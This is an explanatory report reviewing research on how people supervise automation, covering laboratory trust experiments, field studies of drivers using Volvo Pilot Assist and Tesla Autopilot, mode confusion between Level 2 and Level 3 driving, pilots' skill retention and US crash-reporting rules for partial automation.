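The best-known laboratory evidence on how time under automation affects oversight is an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency and described the result as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance.

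When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system, so the decline seems to depend on having something else to do. This qualifies Bainbridge's view, taken from 1950 vigilance research, that people cannot watch a quiet display for long. It also makes the finding more relevant to everyday supervision, since a driver has a phone within reach and the user of an AI agent usually has other work.

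Each stage of a stepwise rollout changes how the machine behaves, and these changes might keep supervisors alert, as variable reliability did here. But a car owner may go a year between updates, which is long enough to get used to each version.

Trust also changes within a single session. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, the person answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, answered again and then rated their trust in the aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it, but the drop was smaller when the person's final answer was right. This milder reaction to harmless failures resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described.

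### Machines that improve or get worse

Because failures weigh more than successes, people could lose trust in a machine while it is getting better. Suppose that each success adds one point of trust and each failure takes away two. If the machine is right with probability $r$, the expected change per trial is

$$r - 2(1 - r) = 3r - 2,$$

which is negative whenever $r$ is below 67%. If the aid improves steadily from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, trust will fall by about 25 points over the first 100 and then rise by about 100 over the rest.

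Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), ran an experiment much like this and did not see the recovery. Participants identified the dominant colour in an image with help from an automated recommendation. One group's aid went from 100% reliable to 50% over 300 trials, while the other group's improved from 50% to 100%. Trust fell in both groups. According to Dalhousie University's *Most people dont trust automation*, a plain-language account of the work, people never regained trust even after the aid had improved past 70% reliability. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

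Neither the arithmetic above nor the simple trust equation, in which the influence of the past gradually fades, can produce a fall that continues after the failures have almost stopped. The result fits better with the idea that faults in early versions leave people wary for a long time, which is an effect of path. Rittenberg and colleagues advised people to start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

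A follow-up by the same laboratory makes the finding less certain. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, recruited 139 people online and analysed the 80 whose own answers were accurate enough to suggest that they were paying attention. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. This time they answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points after every 50 trials for one group and fell by the same amount for the other, but trust stayed flat in both groups.

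Behaviour did change, as measured by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. The switching rate rose by about two percentage points per block in the group with the improving aid and fell by about three in the other group. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. People can evidently come to depend more on a machine without reporting more trust in it, so trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for counting what supervisors miss.

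Both experiments also started with an aid that was right half the time, which is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers. Few companies would release such an aid. The experiment that began at 70% is closer to a real first version, and it showed no lasting wariness. In both of the experiments with two groups, one group finished with a perfect aid and the other with a useless one, so a final difference between the groups could reflect the aid's reliability at that point as easily as its earlier reliability.

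*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports a better-designed experiment, in which people classified ships with the help of an aid that was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 decisions, the aid's reliability changed to 75% for both groups, without any announcement, and stayed there for another 80 decisions. During those 80 decisions, the groups differed only in their earlier experience with the aid.

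A test of stepwise rollouts would need the same structure, but the amount of automation would change instead of its reliability. Some people would reach a given level of automation gradually, and others would start at that level. Neither these experiments nor the driving experiments described below included this comparison.

### Gradual change in someone else's conduct

The closest match to the idea that small changes pass unnoticed comes from research on cheating. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported four laboratory studies in which participants had to catch other people's dishonesty. Participants were less likely to criticise behaviour that worsened gradually than behaviour that worsened in one abrupt shift.

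This experiment does test whether gradual change affects oversight, and its participants acted as supervisors. But they were judging people who might be cheating, and a supervisor may overlook a person's small lie out of politeness or to avoid a quarrel, motives that don't apply to a machine. The behaviour also drifted unannounced, so the result may not apply when a carmaker announces each new function.

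Another reason for caution is that other researchers have alleged that several of Gino's other papers contained fabricated data, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that followed the allegations and in which her co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from, has a page for this paper. A separate team, Welsh and colleagues, found a related effect in four experiments on people's own cheating. They concluded that people excuse it more easily when it develops gradually, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. But excusing one's own conduct is less like supervision than judging someone else's. The most relevant evidence for the unnoticed-changes account is therefore a single paper about human dishonesty, and it needs an independent repeat with machines.

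### Where drivers look, and what they do about it

Driving research has concentrated on the level of automation. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, that compared manual driving with partial automation. The studies had 1,482 participants in total. Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

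With partial automation on, drivers looked away from the road more, by 0.51 standard deviations. In simulators, they also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, by 0.76 standard deviations, but that figure rests on three groups of participants. On real roads, the difference in side tasks was only 0.11 and could easily have been chance. Drivers may be more careful when a crash would hurt them or when an experimenter is in the car. Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies showing no difference in side tasks had gone unpublished, which would make the average too high, but they found no such signs for glances.

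Drivers' mental workload was about the same in manual driving and partial automation, even though it should fall if partial automation gives drivers less to do. Vasta and Biondi suggested that bored drivers look for other things to do until they feel normally busy. In support of this explanation, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding only in the studies that gave them the same extra task in both modes.

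A few of the studies also looked at how drivers changed over time. In some, drivers' reactions to a test signal slowed more during a long drive with partial automation than during a manual one, while others found the opposite. In two of the on-road studies, drivers who had already used partial automation gave more attention to side tasks when it was on. This might be an effect of time spent using it, but people who like to do other things while driving may also be the first to buy such cars.

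Where drivers look can be a misleading measure of whether they would catch a failure, as Victor and colleagues showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes, until it came to a stationary object that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

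The drivers who crashed had seen the object but, in the researchers' interpretation, expected the car to deal with it and did not understand in time that they had to act. A gaze-tracking camera would have classed them as attentive. The experiment therefore shows that an oversight gap can appear without lapses of gaze, after only half an hour with the system. It did not compare different ways of introducing drivers to the system, so it cannot show whether a gradual introduction would have weakened or strengthened their expectation that the car would act.

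In a 2017 simulator study by Hergeth and colleagues, participants drove a Level 3 car, which sometimes asked them to take over. Beforehand, one group read about these requests, another experienced one, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The preparation helped more in the first takeover than in a later one, and the unprepared drivers trusted the car most, both before and after driving it.

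This suggests that a driver who has experienced takeover requests at an earlier stage would handle the first one in a new car better than a newcomer, but that the newcomer would largely catch up after a single takeover. The result modestly supports automating in steps. However, a short introduction before the first drive might provide the same benefit, and Level 3 cars alert the driver to take over, whereas a partly automated car may fail without any signal.

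### One car with several sets of duties

Carmakers usually add new modes without removing the old ones, so a Level 3 car is likely to offer Level 2 as well, and the driver's duties change with the mode. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, tested how well drivers distinguish the two levels. They had 16 people drive a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a highway in Gothenburg. The Level 2 system was real, while a hidden driver simulated Level 3 by controlling the car from the back seat (the Wizard of Oz method). The researchers explained both systems before the drive. Each participant used two different dashboard displays, one in each direction of travel.

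| What went wrong | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Hands kept on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Level 2 switched off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Confusion about the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |
| Attempts to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |

For the last row, the paper gives four drivers in its text but 15 in its table. Four is more likely, because a second analysis of the same drives attributed all errors of this general kind to five people.

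Letting go of the wheel in Level 2 is more worrying than holding it in Level 3. A driver who holds the wheel in Level 3 gives up some comfort but stays ready to drive, whereas one who lets go in Level 2 may have stopped supervising a car that needs it. In two of the 11 Level 2 cases, though, the driver's hands hovered by the wheel, apparently to test what the car would do. Two of the three drivers who were confused after a takeover request were confused because they had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to go back to it, but it returned to manual driving. A driver who expects this could wait for the car to follow a curve when nobody is steering. All three cases occurred at the person's first takeover request, so this error may disappear quickly with practice.

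The study had only 16 drivers and no group using a single mode, so it shows what kinds of confusion occur but not how much of the confusion comes from having two modes. In an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, described by Kim and colleagues, drivers lost track of the mode more often, and made more errors as a result, when the car alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when it offered only Level 2.

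In the second analysis of the Gothenburg drives, *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) looked for the causes of the errors by matching video of each one with what the driver said at the time and in an interview afterwards. They counted 64 errors, including 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers. In 24 of these cases, the driver had not understood what each system was for. When asked about responsibility, one participant said "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time", even though Level 3 allows the driver to stop supervising.

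The researchers traced another 13 errors to experience with earlier automation, mostly the adaptive cruise control in the participants' own cars. One driver assumed they could step in at any moment during Level 3, as with their own car's system, although the instructions for the car in the study ruled that out. This is some of the most direct evidence that an early step can leave people with habits that do not suit a later one. An important limitation is that the researchers recruited only people who already drove with adaptive cruise control, so they could not compare them with newcomers, who would have had no old habits to carry over but might have made other mistakes. Twelve of the errors came from expectations that drivers had picked up elsewhere, for example from articles about other automated cars, which newcomers could also have read.

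Only one of the 13 errors from experience was a case of mode confusion. Drivers in this study mixed up the modes mainly because the car had two of them. Introducing all of the car's automation at once would not remove the confusion, because people buying it as their first automated car would face the same two modes. Selling a car with fewer modes might remove it.

### Skills that last and skills that fade

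Pilots are useful for studying skill because many have spent years flying highly automated aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and serious trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

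The part of a skill that holds up best may not be the part a supervisor needs first. A pilot who can still fly well by hand also has to recognise when an instrument is wrong. Similarly, a programmer may still write good code but have lost track of how an agent's changes fit together.

The experiment concerns changes over whole careers, but it had no matching group of pilots who had flown as long without automation. The weaker reasoning could therefore have causes besides automation. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, so their well-preserved control skills fit Bainbridge's remark about operators who had once run their plants manually.

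### Short sessions and staged failures

Researchers have to stage failures because real ones are too rare. In the earlier invented example, the better system needed correction once per 1,000 miles. A 45-minute drive at 80 kilometres per hour covers about 37 miles, so 100 people each making that drive would meet about four failures in total. Laboratory tasks instead include many failures. In Holland's experiment, a participant saw the aid make about 75 mistakes in one session.

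Frequent failures put people on their guard, as the fading benefit of preparation in Hergeth's study suggests. Participants in an automation study may also expect something to happen before the first failure. Both problems make supervisors look better than they would be on an ordinary commute. But a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants have less reason to be careful. In the model of a supervisor who weighs effort against harm, the best miss rate is $k/(fL)$, which falls when an experiment raises the failure rate $f$ and rises when it reduces the harm $L$. Nobody can tell from the laboratory alone which of these opposing distortions is larger, so a miss rate of 28% on a test track is a poor guide to the rate on a motorway.

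These problems affect comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves, as long as both groups face the same artificial conditions. An experiment can show that people miss more with one system than with another even if both figures are wrong for the real world. Short sessions are a more serious problem for measuring the effect of introducing automation in steps rather than all at once. A stepwise rollout takes months or years, during which people form habits, forget the instructions in the manual and lose old skills. If an experiment compressed the stages into an afternoon, participants would have no time to forget their instructions. Even if stepwise and immediate introduction then produced the same miss rate, the harm from steps might still appear later.

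Studies that follow drivers in their own cars for weeks avoid many of these difficulties. But the drivers usually choose when to use the automation, and they may switch it on mainly where they think it is safe to look away.

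## Drivers observed over weeks and months

In a field study, researchers put cameras in cars and let people drive them for weeks. The automation fails too rarely on real roads for researchers to count how many failures drivers miss, so they count how often drivers look away, let go of the wheel or pick up a phone. Each of these makes drivers more likely to miss a failure but does not show that they missed one.

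### From video to odds ratios

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, has run several of these studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), analysed video of 29 Boston-area commuters who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The drivers could use adaptive cruise control alone or Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, which adds lane centering. After about 90 minutes of training, they drove the car as if it were their own.

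One camera filmed the driver from above, and another filmed the instrument panel, where software read the icons to determine which system was on. Trained analysts marked each time in the video that the driver handled a phone, pressed buttons on the dashboard or steering wheel, ate, groomed or reached for something. The researchers call these visual-manual distractions because they take up the eyes and hands. The analysts separately marked whether both hands were off the wheel. A behaviour had to last at least half a second to count. The researchers kept one data point per second and used only driving above 25 miles per hour on limited-access highways. A daydreaming driver with both hands on the wheel counts as undistracted in data like these, and so would the test-track drivers who watched their car run into an obstacle.

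Studies of this kind usually report their results as odds ratios. If a driver is distracted for a share $p$ of the time, the odds of distraction are $p/(1-p)$. The odds ratio between two periods is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}.$$

In one group of ten drivers, distraction with Pilot Assist rose from 7.4% of the time in the first two weeks to 24.7% in the last two. The share of time rose 3.3-fold, while the odds rose about 4.1-fold, from 0.080 to 0.328. Reagan and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 4.37, using a model that accounts for repeated observations of the same driver. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 15.8, so the true increase could be slight or very large.

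Odds ratios can also make a rare behaviour sound common. In another group, the odds of having both hands off the wheel during the last two weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. But both hands were off the wheel only 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 0.6% without it. An odds ratio also doesn't show how many of the ten drivers changed their behaviour, or how much more likely a crash became.

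### One system in three versions

The first ten drivers had the Volvos between November 2016 and June 2017. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that these drivers became more likely to let go of the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, they were about as engaged as in manual driving, or more so. The level of automation therefore seems to matter as well as the length of use, since drivers became less engaged only when the car also steered. The drivers chose when to use each system, though, so they may have used Pilot Assist on easier stretches of road.

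A Volvo dealership updated the cars' software during routine servicing in June 2017 and again in July 2018, though the researchers had not requested it. After the first update, Pilot Assist kept steering in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second update introduced a more insistent warning to hold the wheel, with an icon that turned red and tones that became more urgent. The researchers recruited ten more drivers between the two updates and another nine after the second. The table shows how much of the time each group spent on visual-manual distractions.

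| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in the first two groups were initially more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but relaxed later. From the start, drivers with the latest software were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist.

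This study comes close to testing successive upgrades, because the cars and the city stayed the same while the system improved. But each driver was new to the car and used only one version, so the study compares newcomers to an early system with newcomers to a later one. To detect an effect of upgrading in steps, the researchers would have needed another group that started on the 2016 software, received both updates and was then compared with the nine newcomers. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that people will supervise better if they get the more capable system on the first day.

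Even the comparison between versions is doubtful, because several other things changed along with the software. During training, the first two groups heard mostly about the system's limits and tried it out themselves, while the last group heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it before driving. The researchers had also changed the recruitment rule from a minimum commuting time to a minimum weekly mileage, and the last group drove more than twice as much as either of the others. Reagan and colleagues thought the updates had "likely influenced" behaviour but could not separate their effect from that of the other changes. They also noted that the middle group used automation very little, even though its version worked in more places than the first. In the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan,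 Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggested another explanation, that people who spend a lot of time on roads where the system works well may become distracted sooner.

The time drivers spent using the system supports that explanation. In the usable video from the first two weeks, the average driver used Pilot Assist for about 10 minutes in the first group, 14 minutes in the second and two hours in the third. The third group therefore had far more experience with the system by the halfway point than the others had after a month. If its drivers were cautious for the first 15 minutes, a two-week average would hide it. The apparent difference between software versions may instead be an effect of hours of use.

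The same figures show that some of the results depend on very little driving. The middle group's fourfold rise in the odds of distraction is based on a total of about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use by ten people in the last two weeks. They were distracted for roughly nine of those minutes, mostly by things like eating and grooming, so one long meal could noticeably change the result.

### Learning when the reminders come

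Another IIHS and MIT study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), recorded much more driving with partial automation. It followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system.

Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel by sensing whether the driver turned it slightly. If the system sensed nothing for a while, a blue light flashed on the screen with a message to nudge the wheel. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added a tone. After further warnings, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

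| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers got more reminders as the weeks passed but let fewer of them escalate. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving were each 9 points higher. When drivers took their hands off again after a reminder, they did so about a second sooner than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues concluded that people had learned the timing of the sequence and used the gaps for other things.

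This may not have made them worse supervisors. Suppose a driver who is not watching has $T$ seconds to react after the system fails. A failure during a lapse of $L$ seconds then goes uncaught only if it happens more than $T$ seconds before the lapse ends. Each lapse therefore exposes the driver for $L - T$ seconds, or not at all if $L$ is shorter than $T$. With $T$ at 5 seconds, a single 20-second lapse gives 15 seconds of exposure. Six 7-second lapses give only 12, although the driver spends more than twice as long not watching. Six 8-second lapses would give 18 and be worse than the single long one. Frequent short lapses can therefore be safer than rare long ones, but only if they are short enough relative to the time the driver has to react. If $T$ were 2 seconds, even the six 7-second lapses would be worse than the single long one.

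The reminders are also an imperfect record of lapses. In about half of the first-stage reminders that the analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but had not turned it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers could silence a reminder with a scroll button or a knee while looking elsewhere. The researchers analysed behaviour only in the seconds around reminders, so the 33-point rise does not describe whole trips.

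Four of the 14 drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. We can learn very little about the other 13 from that driver's average, which is a problem for any study of this size. If a few people do most of the dangerous looking away, the miss rate of a large fleet depends heavily on how many of them there are, and samples of 10 or 14 volunteers are too small to give a useful estimate of that number.

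### More effort at first

A University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity, found that partial automation made driving more demanding for beginners, which seems at first to contradict the other studies. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent cars to 30 commuters who had never used partial automation. Each commuter drove one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan for six to eight weeks.

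Before and after those weeks, the participants drove on two highways near Salt Lake City, with and without automation, while a researcher rode in the car. Every few seconds, a small device taped to the driver's forearm buzzed, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy, so the delay measures mental workload.

In the first session, drivers responded 45 milliseconds more slowly with automation than without it on the straighter of the two highways, and 48 milliseconds more slowly on the winding mountain road. After six to eight weeks, the difference was 20 milliseconds on the straighter highway and 45 on the mountain road. The workload of automated driving thus fell on the straighter highway, but it did not drop below that of manual driving on either road.

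Strayer and colleagues took the slower responses to mean that drivers paid more attention to driving when automation was on. The slower responses could also mean that drivers new to automation were busy checking icons and wondering whether the car would brake, which takes effort without necessarily helping them watch the road. Recordings of brain activity showed no significant difference between automated and manual driving, or between the two sessions. The drivers also had electrodes on their heads and a researcher beside them, so they were unlikely to pick up a phone.

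The weeks in between were more natural and included a control that the Boston studies lacked. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told participants to leave the automation off all day. Analysts coded what the driver did on that day and on an ordinary day from the same week with similar weather, without knowing whether the automation was on.

On days when automation was allowed, drivers texted more with it on than when they chose to drive by hand. But they did not text significantly more than on days when automation was forbidden. Of the activities the researchers coded, only listening to the radio was clearly more common with automation than on those days. The two results for texting probably differ because drivers switched automation off in heavy traffic, roadworks and bad weather, when they would have put the phone away anyway. Comparing automated driving only with manual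 driving that drivers chose therefore overstates the effect of automation, because the difference is partly due to driving conditions.

Smartphone use rose from week to week, even on days when drivers were forbidden to use the automation, and there was no sign that it rose faster with automation. Strayer and colleagues suggested that drivers were getting comfortable with multitasking in these particular cars, whether or not the car was steering.

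### Getting used to the car or to the automation

The studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. At the start, the first two groups in Boston were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, which fits the extra effort that beginners showed in Utah. Both the Utah drivers and the new Autopilot users received more warnings as the weeks passed. Early caution that wears off within hours for some people and weeks for others would explain most of these results.

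The studies differ on how much of the later distraction comes from automation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were new to both the Tesla and Autopilot, so the study could not separate the effects of getting used to each. The Volvo data allow a rough check because the same people also drove by hand. Dividing the odds ratio for Pilot Assist (last two weeks against first two) by the same ratio for manual driving removes changes common to both.

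| Group | Change with Pilot Assist | Change in manual driving | Pilot Assist relative to manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 3.28 | 1.39 | 2.4 |
| Between the updates | 4.37 | 0.87 | 5.0 |
| After both updates | 0.91 | 1.53 | 0.6 |

In the first two groups, distraction grew faster with automation than without it, so getting used to a borrowed car does not explain all of the growth. In the third group, distraction grew more slowly with automation than without it, though these drivers were already so distracted with Pilot Assist that they had less room to get worse. All of these ratios are imprecise, and the change of 3.28 in the first group was not statistically significant.

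The Boston drivers chose when to use automation, so those figures have the weakness that the Utah control was designed to remove. The Utah study has other weaknesses. Its participants had to use the car for commuting, without passengers, and agreed to obey the law in it. The control days also fell in the middle of weeks full of automated driving, so habits formed with automation on could have carried over to the days without it, which would make automation look less harmful than it is. A separate group that drove the same cars for two months without automation would show whether this happened.

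An effect of time seems real but smaller than the most striking odds ratios imply, and part of it probably has nothing to do with automation. The studies provide much less evidence on whether the effect continues. Four or eight weeks is short compared with how long people usually own a car, and Mueller and colleagues did not know whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by the fourth week.

### What drivers have already seen the system do

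How long drivers use a system may also matter less than what happens while they use it. In 2024, researchers in Munich had 45 people drive the same simulated city commute five times over about two weeks, in a partly automated car that tracked their gaze and warned them when they looked away for too long. For 22 of them, the system handled everything until the last drive. In every drive, the other 23 met five situations that the car could not handle, such as certain left turns or heavy rain, and it prompted them to take over each time.

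Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning, ignoring a low speed limit and continuing toward a construction barrier. Drivers who had been taking over regularly reacted sooner. Of the drivers used to a faultless system, 86% stepped in only after passing the speed limit sign, and two hit an obstacle. In the other group, 65% stepped in that late, and one person crashed.

Both groups had spent the same number of drives at the same level of automation, so neither level nor time explains the difference. It apparently came from drivers' experience of the system's limits, which supports the idea that imperfect early versions can leave people more watchful. But the limited system still had its limits on the last day, and the experiment would be better evidence about stepwise rollouts if some drivers had started with that system and moved to the reliable one before the failure.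 The participants were also not randomly assigned, because the researchers ran the two halves of the experiment months apart. And since everyone met the failure on the fifth drive, nobody knows whether they would have reacted faster on the first.

In total, people in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share hardly changed over the five drives. By that measure alone, the two groups would seem to have supervised equally well.

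### What regular users say

Interviews can reach people who have had these systems for years, which no camera study here has done. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed sixty drivers in Australia about how their driving had changed. Drivers described four changes: losing some driving skill, accepting more risk, being less involved in driving, and adapting to the car's warnings. Over-reliance and complacency were common.

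In the interviews, drivers described the fading skill that Bainbridge worried about. But people are poor judges of their own skill, and may either imagine a decline or fail to notice one. The interviews also covered driver assistance in general, so they cannot show which functions caused any decline or whether the order in which drivers got them mattered.

Drivers' stated views on reminders match what the Tesla drivers did. Mueller and colleagues, citing an earlier survey, reported that regular users find the reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike countermeasures such as lockouts. Drivers with those preferences would tolerate many first-stage reminders but keep them from escalating. Users in the survey also believed that doing other things at the wheel was safer with the system on than in manual driving. That belief could be correct for a given lapse, since the car keeps steering,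 but it gives people a reason to lapse more often. Reagan and colleagues cited interviews in which some Tesla owners talked about defeating the sensors to stop the reminders to put their hands on the wheel.

Participants in the Utah study, surveyed every two weeks, reported that automation made driving less stressful and more enjoyable, increasingly so over time, and that they became more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also said that they knew the risks and chose carefully when to use the automation. Strayer and colleagues found that trust in automated systems did not influence how participants evaluated the automation or their experience with it. A carmaker that surveys its customers' trust could easily miss a change in how they supervise the automation, as Holland's laboratory experiment also suggested.

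### When the car changes overnight

Software updates can add automation to a single car in steps. The owner does not have to buy anything and may not notice the change. If small, unannounced changes weaken supervision, the effect should be easiest to find in cars updated this way.

The Volvo study shows how hard it can be to learn what an update has done. The dealership's paperwork confirmed that the software was new but gave little detail about the changes. A researcher who knew the cars well drove them along a familiar 60-mile route and noticed that the automated steering now stayed on almost throughout. In November 2023, more than six years after the first update, Volvo representatives told the team that the car now also let drivers steer more by hand before its lane centering switched off. The researchers needed a test drive and a conversation with the manufacturer to learn about these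 changes, so an ordinary owner is unlikely to work out which situations the car can now handle.

The effect on supervision is uncertain. An owner who has learned to grab the wheel before every tunnel may keep doing so after the car no longer needs it, which is harmless. An owner who notices that the car now handles tunnels may conclude that it can also handle curves that it still cannot. The second update also changed a warning, so drivers who knew the old sequence would have had to learn a new one. Mueller and colleagues noted that many owners already misunderstand lockouts, including some whose own cars have them. Three of the four drivers locked out in their study tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip.

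Frequent updates make this harder to study. The Teslas in the Autopilot study ran twelve software versions, and the study did not examine whether behaviour changed with them. In the Volvo study, both updates came between groups of drivers, so no driver experienced one during their four weeks. Neither study therefore tested what drivers understood about an update or whether they watched the road differently afterwards.

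Carmakers are well placed to test whether introducing automation in steps affects drivers' attention. When an update extends what a car can do, existing owners and people who buy the same model the following week have identical software, but only the owners reached it in steps. Carmakers could compare how long the two groups look away from the road, at first and again after the new buyers have had as many hours with the system as the owners. New buyers may differ from existing owners in age, mileage or enthusiasm for gadgets, so it would be better to also delay the update for a random half of the owners and measure whether attention changes when it arrives. This would show how one more step affects people who already use the system, but carmakers would still need to compare them with new buyers to separate the effect of gradual introduction from the effect of the level of automation.

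## Crash reports and crash investigations of partial automation

Crash records cover millions of cars, far more than any field study, and include many failures that drivers did not catch in time. But they leave out the failures that drivers caught, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from crash records alone.

### Which crashes manufacturers must report

The main national record of partial-automation crashes in the United States comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or injured or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Having to tow a car away used to be enough to require a report, but NHTSA no longer lists it among the Level 2 criteria.

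The order last changed in June 2025. Manufacturers now have five days to report the most severe crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day. They report less severe crashes monthly. When several companies know about the same crash, usually only one has to report it. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer driving.

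The 30-second window prevents a manufacturer from describing a crash as manual driving because the driver grabbed the wheel and switched the system off a second before impact. But it also includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 20 seconds before impact. In a letter commenting on the order, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was on immediately before impact.

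### Why a count is not a rate

The number of crashes that a manufacturer reports depends on much more than how well its customers supervise. Leaving aside crashes that other drivers cause, the simple model of risk used earlier gives

$$N = M \times f \times m \times s \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of crashes reported and $M$ is the distance driven with the system on, in thousands of miles. As before, $f$ is the number of failures per 1,000 miles and $m$ is the miss rate. The share of uncaught failures that end in a reportable crash is $s$, and the share of those crashes that the manufacturer finds out about is $q$. Only $m$ measures supervision. The public sees $N$, but manufacturers do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them.

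In the invented example below, $f$, $m$ and $s$ are combined into a single crash rate.

| Invented manufacturer | Miles with the system on | Reportable crashes per million miles | Reportable crashes | Share it learns about | Crashes it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| B | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| C | 300 million | 0.5 | 150 | 60% | 90 |

Carmaker A's customers crash as often as carmaker B's, but A reports three times as many crashes because its cars send a message when an airbag goes off, while B mostly waits for customers to call. Carmaker C reports as many crashes as A, although C's customers crash half as often per mile.

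The differences between real manufacturers are larger still. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot write rules, examined the Level 2 reports submitted between July 2021 and December 2025. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Tesla submitted 2,439 of them, about 85%. The next-highest manufacturer submitted 99, and nine submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent. Ford submitted 35 reports and learned of at most two of those crashes from its cars' data.

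Ford's data programs did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The company learned of one fatal crash about two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum, and of another after a month, when the NTSB called. A manufacturer that can go a month without learning of a death has probably never learned of many less serious crashes in which an airbag went off.

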